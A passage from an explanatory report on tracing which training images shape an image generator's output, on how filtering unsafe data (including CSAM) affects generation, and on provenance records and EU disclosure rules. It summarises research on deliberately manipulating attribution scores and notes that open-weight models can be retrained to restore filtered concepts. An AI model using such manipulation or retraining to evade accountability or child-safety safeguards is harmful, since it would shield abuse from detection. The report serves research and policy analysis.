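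Later work by some of the same researchers supports the same conclusion. In their 2024 paper on unlearning, Wang and colleagues tested the image-comparison network DINO on a model trained from scratch on 118,287 photographs. For each generated picture, they removed the 4,000 images that DINO ranked highest and retrained the model. Its loss on that picture rose by 0.0081, whether or not they had first trained DINO on the customisation benchmark.

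The benchmark is therefore a reasonable guide to how well a method traces small fine-tunes, but a poor one for base models.

Researchers still lack a good alternative to testing on known fine-tuning sets. *TrueMuse* (2026), which introduces a similar benchmark for music generators, also uses such sets and calls the lack of reliable right answers "a fundamental obstacle". For pictures from Stable Diffusion itself, *Concept-TRAK* (2025) uses a simpler check, in which another AI model judges whether each top-ranked training image contains the concept being traced. If the concept is a particular kind of hat and the image has no hat, the method has probably failed. But an image can show the right hat without having influenced the picture, so passing this check is only weak evidence that the method works.

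### Switching off the parts that saw an image

Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT built a generator from which they can remove any training image without retraining. They proposed the idea in *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2023) and developed it in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024).

Their generator is a diffusion ensemble, a group of diffusion models that work together. Each model trains separately on about half the data. At every denoising step, all the models estimate the noise in the picture, and the ensemble uses the average:

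$$\hat\epsilon=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}\epsilon_k(x_t,t)$$

Here $K$ is the set of models that are switched on, $|K|$ is how many there are, and $\epsilon_k$ is the estimate from model $k$. To remove a training image, the researchers switch off every model that trained on it and generate the picture again from the same starting noise.

This works only if switching off those models doesn't remove any other image as well. Dai and Gifford ensure this by giving each image a different combination of models. Four models are enough for six photographs:

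| Photograph | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| B | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| C | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| D | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| E | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| F | | | ✓ | ✓ |

To remove photograph A, the researchers switch off models 1 and 2. Models 3 and 4 did not train on A, but at least one of them trained on each of the other five photographs. The number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of models, so 22 models, the size of most of Dai and Gifford's ensembles, are enough for 705,432 images.

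The same method can remove a whole source, such as all of one artist's paintings, if every image from that source is assigned to the same combination of models.

The removal is exact in that the remaining models have never trained on the image. For many of their ensembles, however, Dai and Gifford compressed the images with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which may have been trained on some of the same pictures. They therefore also trained a basic autoencoder on separate photographs and used it for two ensembles of celebrity faces.

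Switching off models to remove one image also changes the weight of the others. In the example, both remaining models trained on photograph F, but only one trained on B, so removing A gives F more weight than B, when before they had equal weight. Some of the change in the picture may come from this shift rather than from the loss of A. A finding that the picture hardly changes is therefore more convincing, but the ranking of individual images is less reliable.

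An investigator cannot apply the method to an existing generator such as Stable Diffusion, because the developer has to build the ensemble before training. The method's main use so far has been to study how generators depend on their data in general.

### Comparing the ensemble with retraining

Dai and Gifford checked whether switching off models in an ensemble has similar effects to retraining. They trained one model on 384 small images and 384 more models, each with a different image left out. They also trained an ensemble of 16 models on the same images.

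For each of 1,024 generated pictures, researchers listed the eight training images that looked most similar and the eight whose removal changed the picture most. They then checked whether the two lists had any image in common.

| How the researchers removed images | Pictures for which the lists overlapped |
|---|---|
| Switching off models | 272 of 1,024 (27%) |
| Retraining | 283 of 1,024 (28%) |
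| Expected by chance | 159 of 1,024 (16%) |

The overlap between the most similar and most influential training images is well above chance with both methods, so images that look like the output are somewhat more likely to have influenced it. But for nearly three quarters of the outputs, none of the eight most similar images was among the eight most influential, even though there were only 384 training images.

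The two totals are close, which Dai and Gifford take as evidence that switching off models behaves like retraining. This evidence is fairly weak, because two methods can agree with visual similarity equally often while identifying different images. The comparison doesn't measure how often switching off models and retraining identified the same images.

Dai and Gifford also tried a faster method that estimates the effect of switching off models without generating a new picture each time. Its lists overlapped with the visually similar images for 838 of the 1,024 pictures, far more often than the exact method's lists did. An investigator would probably find the estimate more convincing, although only the exact method removes the images. Dai and Gifford warn against treating visual similarity as the right answer.

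### Counterfactual radius and attribution decay

For any generated picture, the ensemble can produce every alternative version, each with a different source removed. Dai and Gifford call the distance from the original to the most different version the counterfactual radius:

$$R(y)=\max_i\; d(y,\,y_{-i})$$

- $y$ is the original picture.
- $y_{-i}$ is the version generated without source $i$.
- $d$ measures how different two pictures are, for example by comparing their pixels.

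Suppose a model has three training sources, and removing each one separately changes the picture by 2, 5 and 1. The radius is the largest of these changes, 5. If the radius is zero, the model would have produced exactly the same picture with any one source removed. Dai and Gifford call such a picture unattributable.

Exactly unattributable images are rare. In a test with handwritten digits made only of black and white pixels, 14 of 3,731 generated digits had a radius of zero. With ordinary images, tiny differences nearly always remain, so the researchers call an image nearly unattributable if its radius is below a threshold, which they say depends on the purpose.

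Across 23 ensembles, the average radius fell as the training set grew. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), which announced a later version of the research, calls this attribution decay. The later version used 24 ensembles trained on 256 to more than 160,000 images. The radius followed an inverse power law, so each tenfold increase in training data divided it by the same factor. If ten times as much data halved the radius, a hundred times as much would reduce it to a quarter.

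The most influential training images often looked like the generated picture when there were a few hundred of them in the training set, but influence was less closely linked to visual similarity when there were thousands. In an ensemble trained on 8,192 handwritten digits, Dai and Gifford found training images that were very close to the generated digits, but removing them made no visible difference.

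There are several possible explanations for the decay other than the size of the dataset, and MIT reports tests of the main ones:

- The ensemble might be causing it. The researchers trained 1,282 separate models on small datasets with ordinary retraining, and the decay still appeared.
- One image is a smaller share of a larger dataset. The decay persisted when the researchers removed the same fraction of the data each time.
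- A model may process each image fewer times when the dataset is larger. The decay persisted when they kept the number of passes through the data fixed.
- Models that use prompts might behave differently. The decay also appeared in models that take text prompts or category labels.

These tests make it hard to dismiss the result as a side effect of the method, but its strength depends on how one measures the difference between pictures. In the 2024 preprint, the trend was very clear when Dai and Gifford compared pixels, and clear with a version of CLIP. With three other measures, the probability of seeing so strong a trend by chance was 2%, 6% and 14%, so only the first met the usual 5% standard. MIT says the later research found the decay with all four similarity measures it used.

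The results for large datasets are also based on few pictures. Producing every alternative version of one picture took up to several days with 50,000 training images, so the preprint includes only six pictures for each of two ensembles of that size.

### When a group matters but no single image does

According to MIT's announcement, if removing something changes nothing, "it can't be said to be responsible for anything". This is reasonable for one image at a time, but images that each change nothing when removed alone may still have had an effect together.

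Similar images cause the same difficulty as duplicates do in leave-one-out retraining. If a model needs at least one of 100 similar photographs to draw a certain kind of scene, removing any one of them changes nothing, but removing all 100 would make the scene impossible.

Dai and Gifford say in the preprint that they did not study removing several sources together, so it matters a great deal what counts as one source. One of their ensembles was trained on portraits by 744 artists, and MIT illustrates its announcement with a picture that hardly changes when any one of 744 artists is missing. In the preprint, the portrait dataset contains only 1,336 images, so removing an artist means removing fewer than two images on average. In the largest dataset, of 162,770 celebrity photographs, removing a person means removing about 20.

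One of the paper's checks used larger groups, treating each digit from 0 to 9 as a single source, so removing the source for 7 removed every 7 from the training set. The model then drew the missing digit less often, and switching off models reduced how often it appeared by about as much as retraining did. The same kind of model can therefore depend heavily on a category without depending on any one image in it.

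In their unlearning paper, Wang and colleagues repeated their removal test with 1,000 and 4,000 images as well as 500, which gives further evidence about groups. The table shows the average squared pixel difference between the old and new pictures.

| Images removed | Chosen at random | Chosen by unlearning | Chosen by D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.041 | 0.051 | 0.059 |
| 1,000 | 0.041 | 0.057 | 0.064 |
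| 4,000 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.078 |

Removing 4,000 random images changed the pictures by about 0.04, no more than removing 500 did, so most of that change is probably chance variation between training runs. When D-TRAK chose the 4,000 images (3.4% of the training set), the change nearly doubled.

Serrà and colleagues retrained their model after removing a random 40% of the training data, and the new pictures were still strikingly similar to the old ones. Removing images at random leaves plenty of every common kind, so the model can learn much the same things from the rest. Removing all the images of one kind would be a very different test, even if it meant removing far fewer images.

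A company could therefore train on thousands of abusive images and correctly say that its model would have produced a particular harmful picture even if any single one had been left out. That would not show that the model could have produced the picture without the whole set. Dai accepts the general point. In *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, Yavuz (2026) quotes him saying that if someone removed every artwork from the dataset, "obviously the model wouldn't exist".

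Yavuz's article also discusses what would happen if a developer removed all of David Hockney's paintings from the training data. Dai calls such scenarios speculative but says the model might still produce something like *A Bigger Splash* if traces of it remained, for example in parodies or photographs that show the painting.

### Why groups are hard to test

An investigator would ideally test every possible group of images, but there are far too many groups. A set of 118,287 images contains about 7 billion pairs, before counting groups of three or more. Most methods therefore score images individually and take the highest-scoring ones as a group. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in the unlearning paper that this can miss interactions between images.

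The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, deals with some of these interactions. It measures how much each image adds to every possible combination of the others and takes an average. Suppose that a model needs at least one of two nearly identical photographs to draw a face. Removing either one changes nothing, so a leave-one-out test gives both a score of zero. To calculate the Shapley value, we add the photographs one at a time:

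- If photograph A comes first, it makes the face possible, and B then adds nothing.
- If B comes first, it makes the face possible, and A then adds nothing.

Each photograph contributes 1 in one order and 0 in the other, so each scores ½ on average. The two scores add up to 1, the effect of removing both.

Shapley values would give each of 100 interchangeable photographs a score of 1/100. Together, these scores correctly reflect that the group matters, but each is so small that a rough estimate could easily miss it. Researchers have to estimate the scores because calculating them exactly requires training models on every combination of images, which is impossible for a large dataset.

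Choosing the group of training images in advance is more practical. An investigator who suspects that a model learned something from a particular website, or from all the nude images in its training data, can test that group by retraining a small model or repeating a fine-tune. The result applies only to the group and model tested, but it is more useful than thousands of separate scores close to zero.

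### What the decay implies for commercial generators

LAION-5B has about 36,000 times as many entries as the largest dataset Dai and Gifford used, so if the trend continued, a single image would usually have even less influence on a commercial generator. Dai and Gifford extend the trend to 100 million images and predict changes too small to see. But that is more than 600 times the size of their largest dataset, and nobody has tested whether the trend continues that far.

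The models were also much smaller and simpler. Dai and Gifford used 15 graphics cards and trained their models mostly on narrow subjects such as digits, clothes, faces or paintings. As with Kadkhodaie and colleagues' experiments on faces, the result may not apply to subjects with few training images. If a web-scale dataset has only three photographs of a private individual, removing them could leave the model unable to draw that person. The average radius for a whole dataset can hide such exceptions.

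Memorised images are the clearest exception. Carlini and colleagues extracted near-copies of some training images from Stable Diffusion, even though its training set was thousands of times larger than any of Dai and Gifford's. An investigator can trace such a copy by comparing it with the original.

A leave-one-out test could fail for a memorised photograph, because the training set usually holds many copies of it and removing one leaves the rest. The counterfactual radius could then be close to zero even though the model had copied the photograph. An image that is "unattributable" in Dai and Gifford's sense may therefore be a copy of a training image.

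James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told MIT that the research gives reason to think "attribution will fail for interesting models". That seems right for typical pictures from a large model and for methods that look for one responsible image, but it is too pessimistic about memorised photographs and fine-tuned models. A fine-tuning set of 20 photographs is smaller than any dataset in the study, and training images had the most influence when the dataset was small.

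### Images that rank highly for everything

A high score can also have little to do with the picture under investigation. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026) describes this problem in music generators, where earlier studies found that a few training items ranked as the most influential for almost every output. If a company used such scores to pay musicians, the owners of those few items would receive part of almost every payment.

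The paper divides each score into three parts: the item's influence on the model as a whole, on a group of similar outputs, and on the one output. The first two parts were significant in every music model and with every attribution method tested.

Image attribution can return the same training images for different pictures, as Serrà and colleagues found with one unlearning method. An investigator can check for this by tracing some unrelated pictures from the same model. If a photograph ranks first for a harmful picture but also for a bowl of fruit and a mountain, its rank is very weak evidence of where the harmful picture came from.

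### Deliberate manipulation

The errors described so far are all accidental. But people who supply data or train models may gain from changing the scores, especially if payments or blame depend on them.

A data supplier can inflate the measured influence of its data by altering it. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, studied a system that pays suppliers when their data ranks among the most influential. By making imperceptible changes to images, a dishonest supplier could raise its payment to between 1.85 and 6.43 times the honest amount. One of the study's two methods relied on the tendency of unusual training examples to get high influence scores. The supplier did not need access to the model's weights or to the other suppliers' data.

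Similar problems arise when several organisations train a model together without sharing their data. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, found that one participant could greatly increase its measured contribution without making the model less accurate. This made most honest participants appear to have contributed less than they had. Checks designed to detect suspicious model updates did not catch the manipulation.

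The organisation that trains the model has the most control over attribution results. In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) trained image classifiers so that a randomly chosen training image would come first in the influence ranking. They succeeded for 64% to 88% of the images they tried, depending on the dataset, while keeping accuracy within 3% of an honestly trained model's. They also proved that the scores of some images cannot be manipulated this way, whatever model the developer trains.

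In a dispute over a harmful picture, a developer would more likely want to lower the rank of an embarrassing training image. Yadav and colleagues tested raising images' ranks, but raising enough other images above the embarrassing one would lower its rank.

These experiments show that a model can work normally while its influence scores are misleading, so testing the quality of its output is not enough to detect the problem. But they used classifiers and, in one case, a text generator, so they don't show how easily someone could manipulate the scores of a large image generator, where the scores are already difficult to calculate.

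According to Yadav and colleagues, an auditor can often detect scores that a developer made up by submitting test examples and checking whether the results are consistent. If the developer manipulated the training instead, the auditor could calculate every score correctly and still get a misleading ranking. Detecting this manipulation requires access to the training process or its logs. For a small fine-tune, an independent expert could repeat the training from the original images instead of relying on the developer's model.

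## Whether removing harmful images prevents harmful outputs

Developers filter harmful images out of their datasets, hoping to make their models safer. Filtering can also serve as a counterfactual test of how a whole group of images affects a model's outputs. If developers filter out violent photographs and the model still produces some violent images, either the filter missed some photographs or the model learned to depict violence from other pictures.

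### Combining things a model learned separately

A model can learn about avocados from some pictures and chairs from others, then draw a chair shaped like an avocado. Researchers call this compositional generalisation. They often study it with simple shapes so they can control exactly which combinations the training set contains.

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, used circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. Training on four of the eight combinations was enough for a model to learn to draw others. A picture is correct only if its shape, colour and size are all correct, so if errors are independent, the model's chance of success is its accuracy on each property multiplied together. A model that gets each property right half the time will get all three right only 12.5% of the time, while one that gets each right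 90% of the time will succeed 73% of the time. The ability to combine properties can therefore seem to appear suddenly, even though each skill improved gradually.

Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested more skills in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* When each shape appeared in training with two colours on average, about 40% of the pictures of new pairings of shape and colour were correct, rising to 100% with six or more colours per shape. Adding more pictures of the same pairings did not reliably improve accuracy.

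The models still failed on some combinations. Models trained on 75% of the possible pairings of shape and number drew the right shape for only 10% of the new pairings, mostly because the objects touched and merged. The models also did poorly outside the range of their training data. After training on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels, they handled new sizes within that range well but always failed at 27 pixels or more.

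Large models also combine some concepts more easily than others. Okawa and colleagues show that a version of Stable Diffusion can draw lizards and goldfish in unusual colours but struggles to recolour a panda, and changes the background or lighting instead. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) suggests one reason for such differences. CLIP did better on new pairs of objects when the individual objects were common in its training data.

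These results confirm that a harmful output doesn't have to come from harmful training images of the same kind. But models fail at some combinations that look easy, so an investigator can't assume that a model produced a particular harmful scene by combining harmless pictures.

### Training the same model with and without unsafe images

In the most direct test of filtering, Friedrich and colleagues trained the same generator several times on about 8 million images, changing the share of unsafe images each time. They then gave each version 10,000 prompts, of which 9,000 were meant to produce unsafe images and 1,000 were harmless.

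| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of generated pictures |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Unsafe training images made the model less safe, but removing every image the filter flagged reduced unsafe output only from 20.6% to 16.6%. This reduction appeared only with prompts meant to produce unsafe images. With harmless prompts, about 1% of the generated images were unsafe regardless of the training data.

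The share of unsafe images in the training data mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images, 20.6% of a model's output was unsafe when the training set had 8 million images, and 26.2% when it had 1 million. A developer can therefore make a model safer by filtering a fixed share of a huge dataset, even if many unsafe images remain.

Friedrich and colleagues also checked whether images the filter had missed explained the remaining 16.6%. They removed every image that any of four classifiers had flagged, 14.7% of the total, and the model still produced unsafe pictures 13.6% of the time. Replacing the text encoder with one designed for safety reduced the original 16.6% to 9.6%, so some of the problem came from outside the image dataset. Combination probably explains much of the rest, though the experiment did not test this separately. Because the definition of "unsafe"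 was broad, these percentages don't show how well filtering works against sexual images in particular.

### Two accounts of the early Stable Diffusion models

People used early versions of Stable Diffusion to make CSAM. The models may have gained this ability by learning directly from abuse images in LAION-5B, by combining lawful sexual images of adults with ordinary pictures of children, or both. Thorn lists each as a known way for a general-purpose model to become able to produce CSAM.

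*Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023) examined the misuse of image generators six months before the Stanford audit of LAION-5B. Courthouse News reports that the earlier research assumed the models were combining concepts, and that the audit found they were "instead trained on images of child sexual abuse". The word "instead" is misleading, because models trained on abuse images may also combine concepts. Thiel was more careful in the audit, writing, according to 404 Media, that the amount of CSAM did not necessarily mean it had drastically changed what the models could do beyond combining concepts, but that "it likely does still exert influence".

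Combination was probably more important. The audit's 3,226 suspected entries make up about one in 1.8 million of LAION-5B. The smallest nonzero share of unsafe images that Friedrich and colleagues tested was 0.6%, more than 10,000 times higher. Even if the audit missed most of the CSAM, it was a tiny part of the data, whereas sexual images of adults and ordinary pictures of children were both common.

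This evidence is indirect, however. A few images can strongly affect what a model generates from a prompt that closely matches their captions, and models sometimes memorise images, especially repeated ones. The developers trained on selected parts of LAION-5B, where the share of CSAM may have been higher than in the full dataset.

To separate the two accounts, a researcher would need to compare models trained on different versions of the same dataset:

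- One version would leave out only the abuse images. If the model could still produce CSAM just as easily, combination would be enough to explain the ability.
- Another would keep the abuse images but leave out lawful sexual content. If the model could still produce CSAM, direct training would be enough.

Researchers cannot lawfully train a model on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to test whether removing it prevents harmful outputs, but they could run a similar experiment with a harmless subject, such as dogs wearing hats. They would train one model on pictures of dogs and pictures of hats, but none of dogs in hats, and train another on the same pictures plus a few of dogs in hats. Comparing the two models' attempts to generate dogs in hats would show how much a few direct examples add to what a model can do by combining the two concepts. The answer might be different for CSAM.

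The available evidence makes it likely that the early models could have produced CSAM without training on any, but it doesn't show how much the abuse images added to that ability. Removing them was still necessary, because using a record of a child's abuse to build a product harms that child again, whatever the effect on the model.

### Three filtering policies

Developers have three main options:

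| Policy | What stays in the training set | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove known illegal images | Lawful sexual content, pictures of children and any abuse images not on a list | The model can still combine lawful images |
| Remove all sexual content | Pictures of children and any sexual content the filter misses | It is hard to define and detect sexual content |
| Separate sexual content from pictures of children | Only one of the two, plus anything the filter misses | The model loses a large category of lawful images |

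The first policy is the narrowest and removes the fewest lawful images. It addresses direct training on CSAM, but not a model's ability to combine concepts learned from other images. For this reason, Thorn says in a review of its work with developers that removing CSAM alone "isn't enough." Thorn also warns that general filters for adult content can miss signs specific to CSAM, so a developer that adopts either of the other policies still needs to look for CSAM separately.

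The second and third policies overlap. A developer building one general-purpose model can separate sexual content from pictures of children by removing all of either from the training data. It could also build two models, one trained without sexual content and one without pictures of children, but it would then have to prevent anyone from merging them or retraining one on the other's data.

In its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, Stability AI promises to remove CSAM from its training data and to separate depictions of children from adult sexual content. Ten companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, initially agreed to principles from Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human that cover the risk of a model producing CSAM, either because it was trained on CSAM or because it combines what it learned from depictions of children and from adult sexual content.

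### What happened with Stable Diffusion 2

Stability AI tried something close to the second policy in November 2022. For Stable Diffusion 2, it removed training images with high scores for explicit content. Fortune (2022) reported that the new version made it harder to produce sexual images, and that the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, attributed this to the cleaned data.

Many users objected. The Decoder quotes a moderator of an online group who compared the model to an artist's brush, which doesn't stop anyone from painting anything. Mostaque replied that no critic had given a comprehensible reason for releasing a model trained on both sexual content and pictures of children. Within weeks Stability AI released version 2.1, and its *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) lists "less restrictive dataset filtering" among the changes.

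The filter reduced sexual output, but according to Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, later research showed that the Stable Diffusion 2 models could still generate explicit images. These models are also a poor test of filtering alone, because Stability AI changed the text encoder at the same time. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiments, changing the encoder could affect safety more than removing the flagged images did.

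Stricter filtering in a new version also doesn't affect people who keep using the old one. Two years later, Thorn reported that offenders still mostly used models derived from an earlier version of Stable Diffusion.

OpenAI filtered sexual images from the training data for DALL-E 2, which came out a few months before the first Stable Diffusion. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that people had used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make sexual images of particular individuals. But OpenAI also kept the model's weights private, checked prompts and outputs, and suspended suspicious users, so comparing DALL-E 2 with Stable Diffusion doesn't show how much the filtering contributed.

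### A test of removing pictures of children

In a study presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026, Creţu and colleagues tested the other way to separate the two kinds of image, which is to remove pictures of children. They could not lawfully test whether models produced CSAM, so they used images of children wearing glasses as a substitute. These also combine two concepts that a model can learn separately.

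The researchers first compared more than 20 automatic methods for finding pictures of children. The best method found about 94% of the pictures. In a dataset with 100 million pictures of children, it would miss about 6 million.

Creţu and colleagues then trained generators on filtered and unfiltered versions of two public datasets and asked people to judge the results. Filtering made it harder to get a picture of a child wearing glasses, but users needed only a modest number of extra attempts. The children in the pictures also looked several years older on average. The researchers conclude that filtering gives limited protection to closed models, which people can use only through a company's service, and none to open ones.

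Creţu and colleagues tested whether a perfect filter on training images would help by using a cartoon character created after an older model was trained. The model could not draw the character from any prompt they tried, but it could after further training. A perfect filter might therefore stop people from getting a concept by prompting alone, but it can't stop someone who has the weights of an open model from training it to add the concept later.

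The study is a limited guide to CSAM, because a child wearing glasses is a simpler idea and the test covered only pictures with visible faces. In the main experiments, the text encoder and autoencoder were also pre-trained on other data that the researchers had not filtered. Better detection could make filtering more effective for closed models. Creţu and colleagues mention an earlier model whose developers removed all pictures of people from its training data and then could not get it to draw a person. This suggests a broad enough filter can work against prompting, but few companies would sell a general-purpose generator that can't draw people.

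Extra attempts also help a closed service more than the study's main result might suggest, because each attempt gives the company another chance to detect and suspend the user. Creţu and colleagues tested filtering on its own, and they say researchers should also measure how it works alongside other safeguards.

### What filtering costs

Friedrich and colleagues found that removing unsafe images caused no measurable loss of picture quality. Creţu and colleagues also found little change in a standard quality measure after removing pictures of children, but noticed problems with related subjects.

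On one dataset, the filtered model was worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most of its playground pictures had included children. On both datasets, women generated from the prompt "mother" looked older. A filter with fewer false alarms avoided some of these changes but caused others. A standard quality score can hide such losses because it averages over many subjects. Filters can also remove some groups of people more often than others, as happened with CommonPool.

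The most accurate methods for finding pictures of children need a lot of computing power, and checking billions of images by hand would be extremely expensive. Hobbyists may also find it harder than companies to get CSAM detection tools. Thorn suggests that larger organisations could release filtered datasets for hobbyists after independent auditors have checked the data.

Outsiders often can't tell which of these drawbacks a company has accepted. In Koltermann (2026), *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Creţu says that many companies publicly support child-safety recommendations without disclosing which measures they use or how well those measures work. A test of the finished model is much more informative than a promise to separate two kinds of image.

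### Models that nobody can recall

Cleaning a dataset doesn't change models already trained on it, so the release of Re-LAION-5B did not affect the versions of Stable Diffusion trained on the original data. Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm was in the models, not the datasets, and that there were probably thousands of models based on one early version.

The developer of an open model can release a safer version but can't delete the copies people have downloaded or the models they have built from them, whereas a company that runs a closed model can replace it for every user at once. ABC News reports that Runway, which had released the version most associated with explicit images, removed it from a hosting site in August 2024. That was almost two years after its release, and Thorn found no sign that other platforms had removed it. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Thiel's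 audit had called for models based on that version to be withdrawn if they lacked safeguards, but warned that the effects of its training would last "for some time to come".

Thorn doubts that better filtering by the original developers would have prevented most of the misuse. The models most popular with offenders had been trained further on adult sexual content, usually by hobbyists, who would have had to filter their own data too. Even fine-tuning on harmless images can weaken the effect of filtering. When Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their cleanest model on a small set of safe photographs, its rate of unsafe output rose by 8.7 percentage points.

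Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards are worthwhile even if they only make misuse harder. Creţu and colleagues counter this kind of argument by saying that people who seek CSAM are highly motivated, already break the law and may share the cost of getting around obstacles. Both points are reasonable because they concern different users. A small obstacle may stop a teenager from impulsively making a fake picture of a classmate, but it is unlikely to stop an offender who already has an older model.

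## What records of training data can establish

A provenance record lists where data came from, how the developer processed it and which model used it. If it has an entry for each image, it can show whether a particular photograph was in the training set. Without such a record, even a developer that filtered its data carefully may be unable to tell a year later. Membership inference, which estimates the answer from the model's behavior, is a poor substitute. Most of the records that developers publish describe only categories of data.

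### One photograph in a good record

Suppose that an amateur photographer puts a picture of a lighthouse on her own website, and a developer's program downloads it. An item-level record, with one entry per image, might contain this:

| Field | Entry for the photograph |
|---|---|
| Source address | The address of the image file and of the page around it |
| Download date | 14 March 2025 |
| Hashes of the original file | One cryptographic, one perceptual |
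| Caption | "Lighthouse at dusk" |
| Filter decisions | Passed the explicit-content filter and the caption filter, with the version of each |
| Processing | Resized, with a hash of the new file |
| Dataset version | Added in version 3, removed from version 4 at the photographer's request |
| Models | Model A trained on version 3, model B on version 4 |

In December 2026 the photographer asks whether the developer used her picture. The developer computes the hash of her file, finds the entry and tells her that it trained model A, but not model B, on a dataset containing the photograph. If she has only a smaller copy, the developer can still find the entry using the perceptual hash.

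The answer would be weaker if the records left out a field. Anyone checking them would need the filter decisions to tell whether the developer downloaded the photograph and then discarded it, and the dataset versions to tell the two models apart.

The record also needs to show whether model B started from model A's weights, because in that case the photograph may have contributed to both. If training stopped before the program had gone through the whole dataset, it may never have reached the photograph. To rule that out, the developer has to log the order in which the program used the images, or the random number that determined the order.

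Even a complete record of the training data shows only that the developer used a photograph, not that the photograph influenced a particular output. But most attribution methods need the training images, so a good record makes it possible to estimate that influence later.

### The same photograph in a list of links

The photograph may instead be in a dataset that contains links to images but not the images themselves. The datasheet published with *LAION-5B*, the paper that introduced the dataset of the same name, lists the image's width and height among the fields for each entry, but no hash or download date. LAION could not guarantee that the linked images would continue to exist, offered no archive of them and did not save the raw data.

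An investigator who opens the link in December 2026 may find one of these:

- **The page has gone.** The caption suggests that there was once a picture of a lighthouse, but not which one. The investigator also can't tell whether the developer downloaded it before it disappeared.
- **The address leads to a different picture.** The photographer let her domain name lapse, and its new owner uses the same address for a shoe advertisement. An investigator who trusts the link will conclude that the model trained on shoes. The recorded width and height may expose the mistake, but only if the new picture has different dimensions.
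- **The photograph has moved.** A search for its new address finds nothing, although the dataset still contains the old one.

Dates can be just as unreliable. According to the datasheet, LAION filtered the data between September 2021 and January 2022 and began releasing it in March 2022. But LAION wrote in 2024 that the dataset was based on web crawls up to September 2022, six months after the release began. A date for each entry would have shown which account was correct.

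The datasheet advises people who want a picture removed to ask the website's host to delete it, and says it will then be "automatically removed from LAION-5B". Deleting the picture may destroy the best evidence of what the link led to, so anyone who follows this advice should keep the original file.

### Hashes that LAION made for another purpose

LAION filled part of this gap with stored hashes. It had computed them in March 2023 to guard against swapped pictures, and it later reused them in its clean-up. In February 2024 the Internet Watch Foundation sent LAION a list of 1.5 million image hashes, and LAION found 11 matches. In March the foundation sent a list of 2.2 million, and LAION found six more matches without downloading anything again. A developer with stored hashes can repeat the check whenever a child-protection body adds to its list.

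LAION had also computed two types of cryptographic hash, MD5 and SHA-1. The two child-protection charities supplied MD5 hashes and Thiel supplied SHA hashes, so a developer with only one type could not have used all the lists. A developer starting today should add a newer type, because people can deliberately create two different files with the same MD5 or SHA-1 hash.

However, LAION computed these hashes about a year after releasing the dataset. The hash is missing if the link died during that year, and it belongs to the wrong picture if the image at the link changed. A developer who downloaded the images in 2022 may therefore have trained on some that LAION never hashed. The best time to compute a hash is when the file is downloaded.

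### Datasheets and Content Credentials

A datasheet is a set of standard questions and answers about a dataset, an idea that Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. According to its datasheet, LAION-5B contains sexually explicit and racist material, and it may be possible to identify people in it. This is a useful warning to developers, but a datasheet has no entries for individual images. An outsider could look for a particular image in LAION-5B's public list of links, but would have only the datasheet if the dataset were secret.

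Content Credentials are a technical standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A credential is a signed statement attached to an image file. It can identify the camera or program that made the image and list later edits. It also includes a hash of the image, so software can detect whether someone has changed the picture without updating the credential.

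A credential on a generated picture can identify the generator. It can also list "ingredients", such as a photograph the user uploaded, which would help when someone has altered a real picture. It doesn't normally list the images the generator trained on. Developers can also attach credentials to datasets and models, but a credential for a whole dataset would not identify a particular training image unless it linked to a record of that image.

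European law now requires AI-generated images to carry a machine-readable mark, and generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). The mark may help investigators recognise AI-generated images, but the duty to apply it is separate from the duty to disclose training data.

### The EU's summary of training content

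The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. What the photographer could learn from it depends on how the developer got her picture:

- If the developer scraped it from the web, the summary must list the top 10% of scraped domain names, ranked by the amount of content taken. For smaller companies it is the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A large photo-sharing site would probably be on the list, but her own website almost certainly wouldn't.
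- If it came from a public dataset, the developer must name that dataset if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. She could then search the dataset herself.
- If it came from a private collection, the developer must name the collection only if its use is publicly known.
- If an agency licensed it to the developer, the summary need only state that the developer has licensed images.

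The template doesn't require developers to disclose individual works. The Commission recommends but does not require that they tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped a particular website. The AI Office, which enforces these rules, can check whether a developer filled in the template correctly, but will not check whether the developer used a specific image.

The duty began on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, notes that providers of models released before the duty began generally have until August 2027 to comply.

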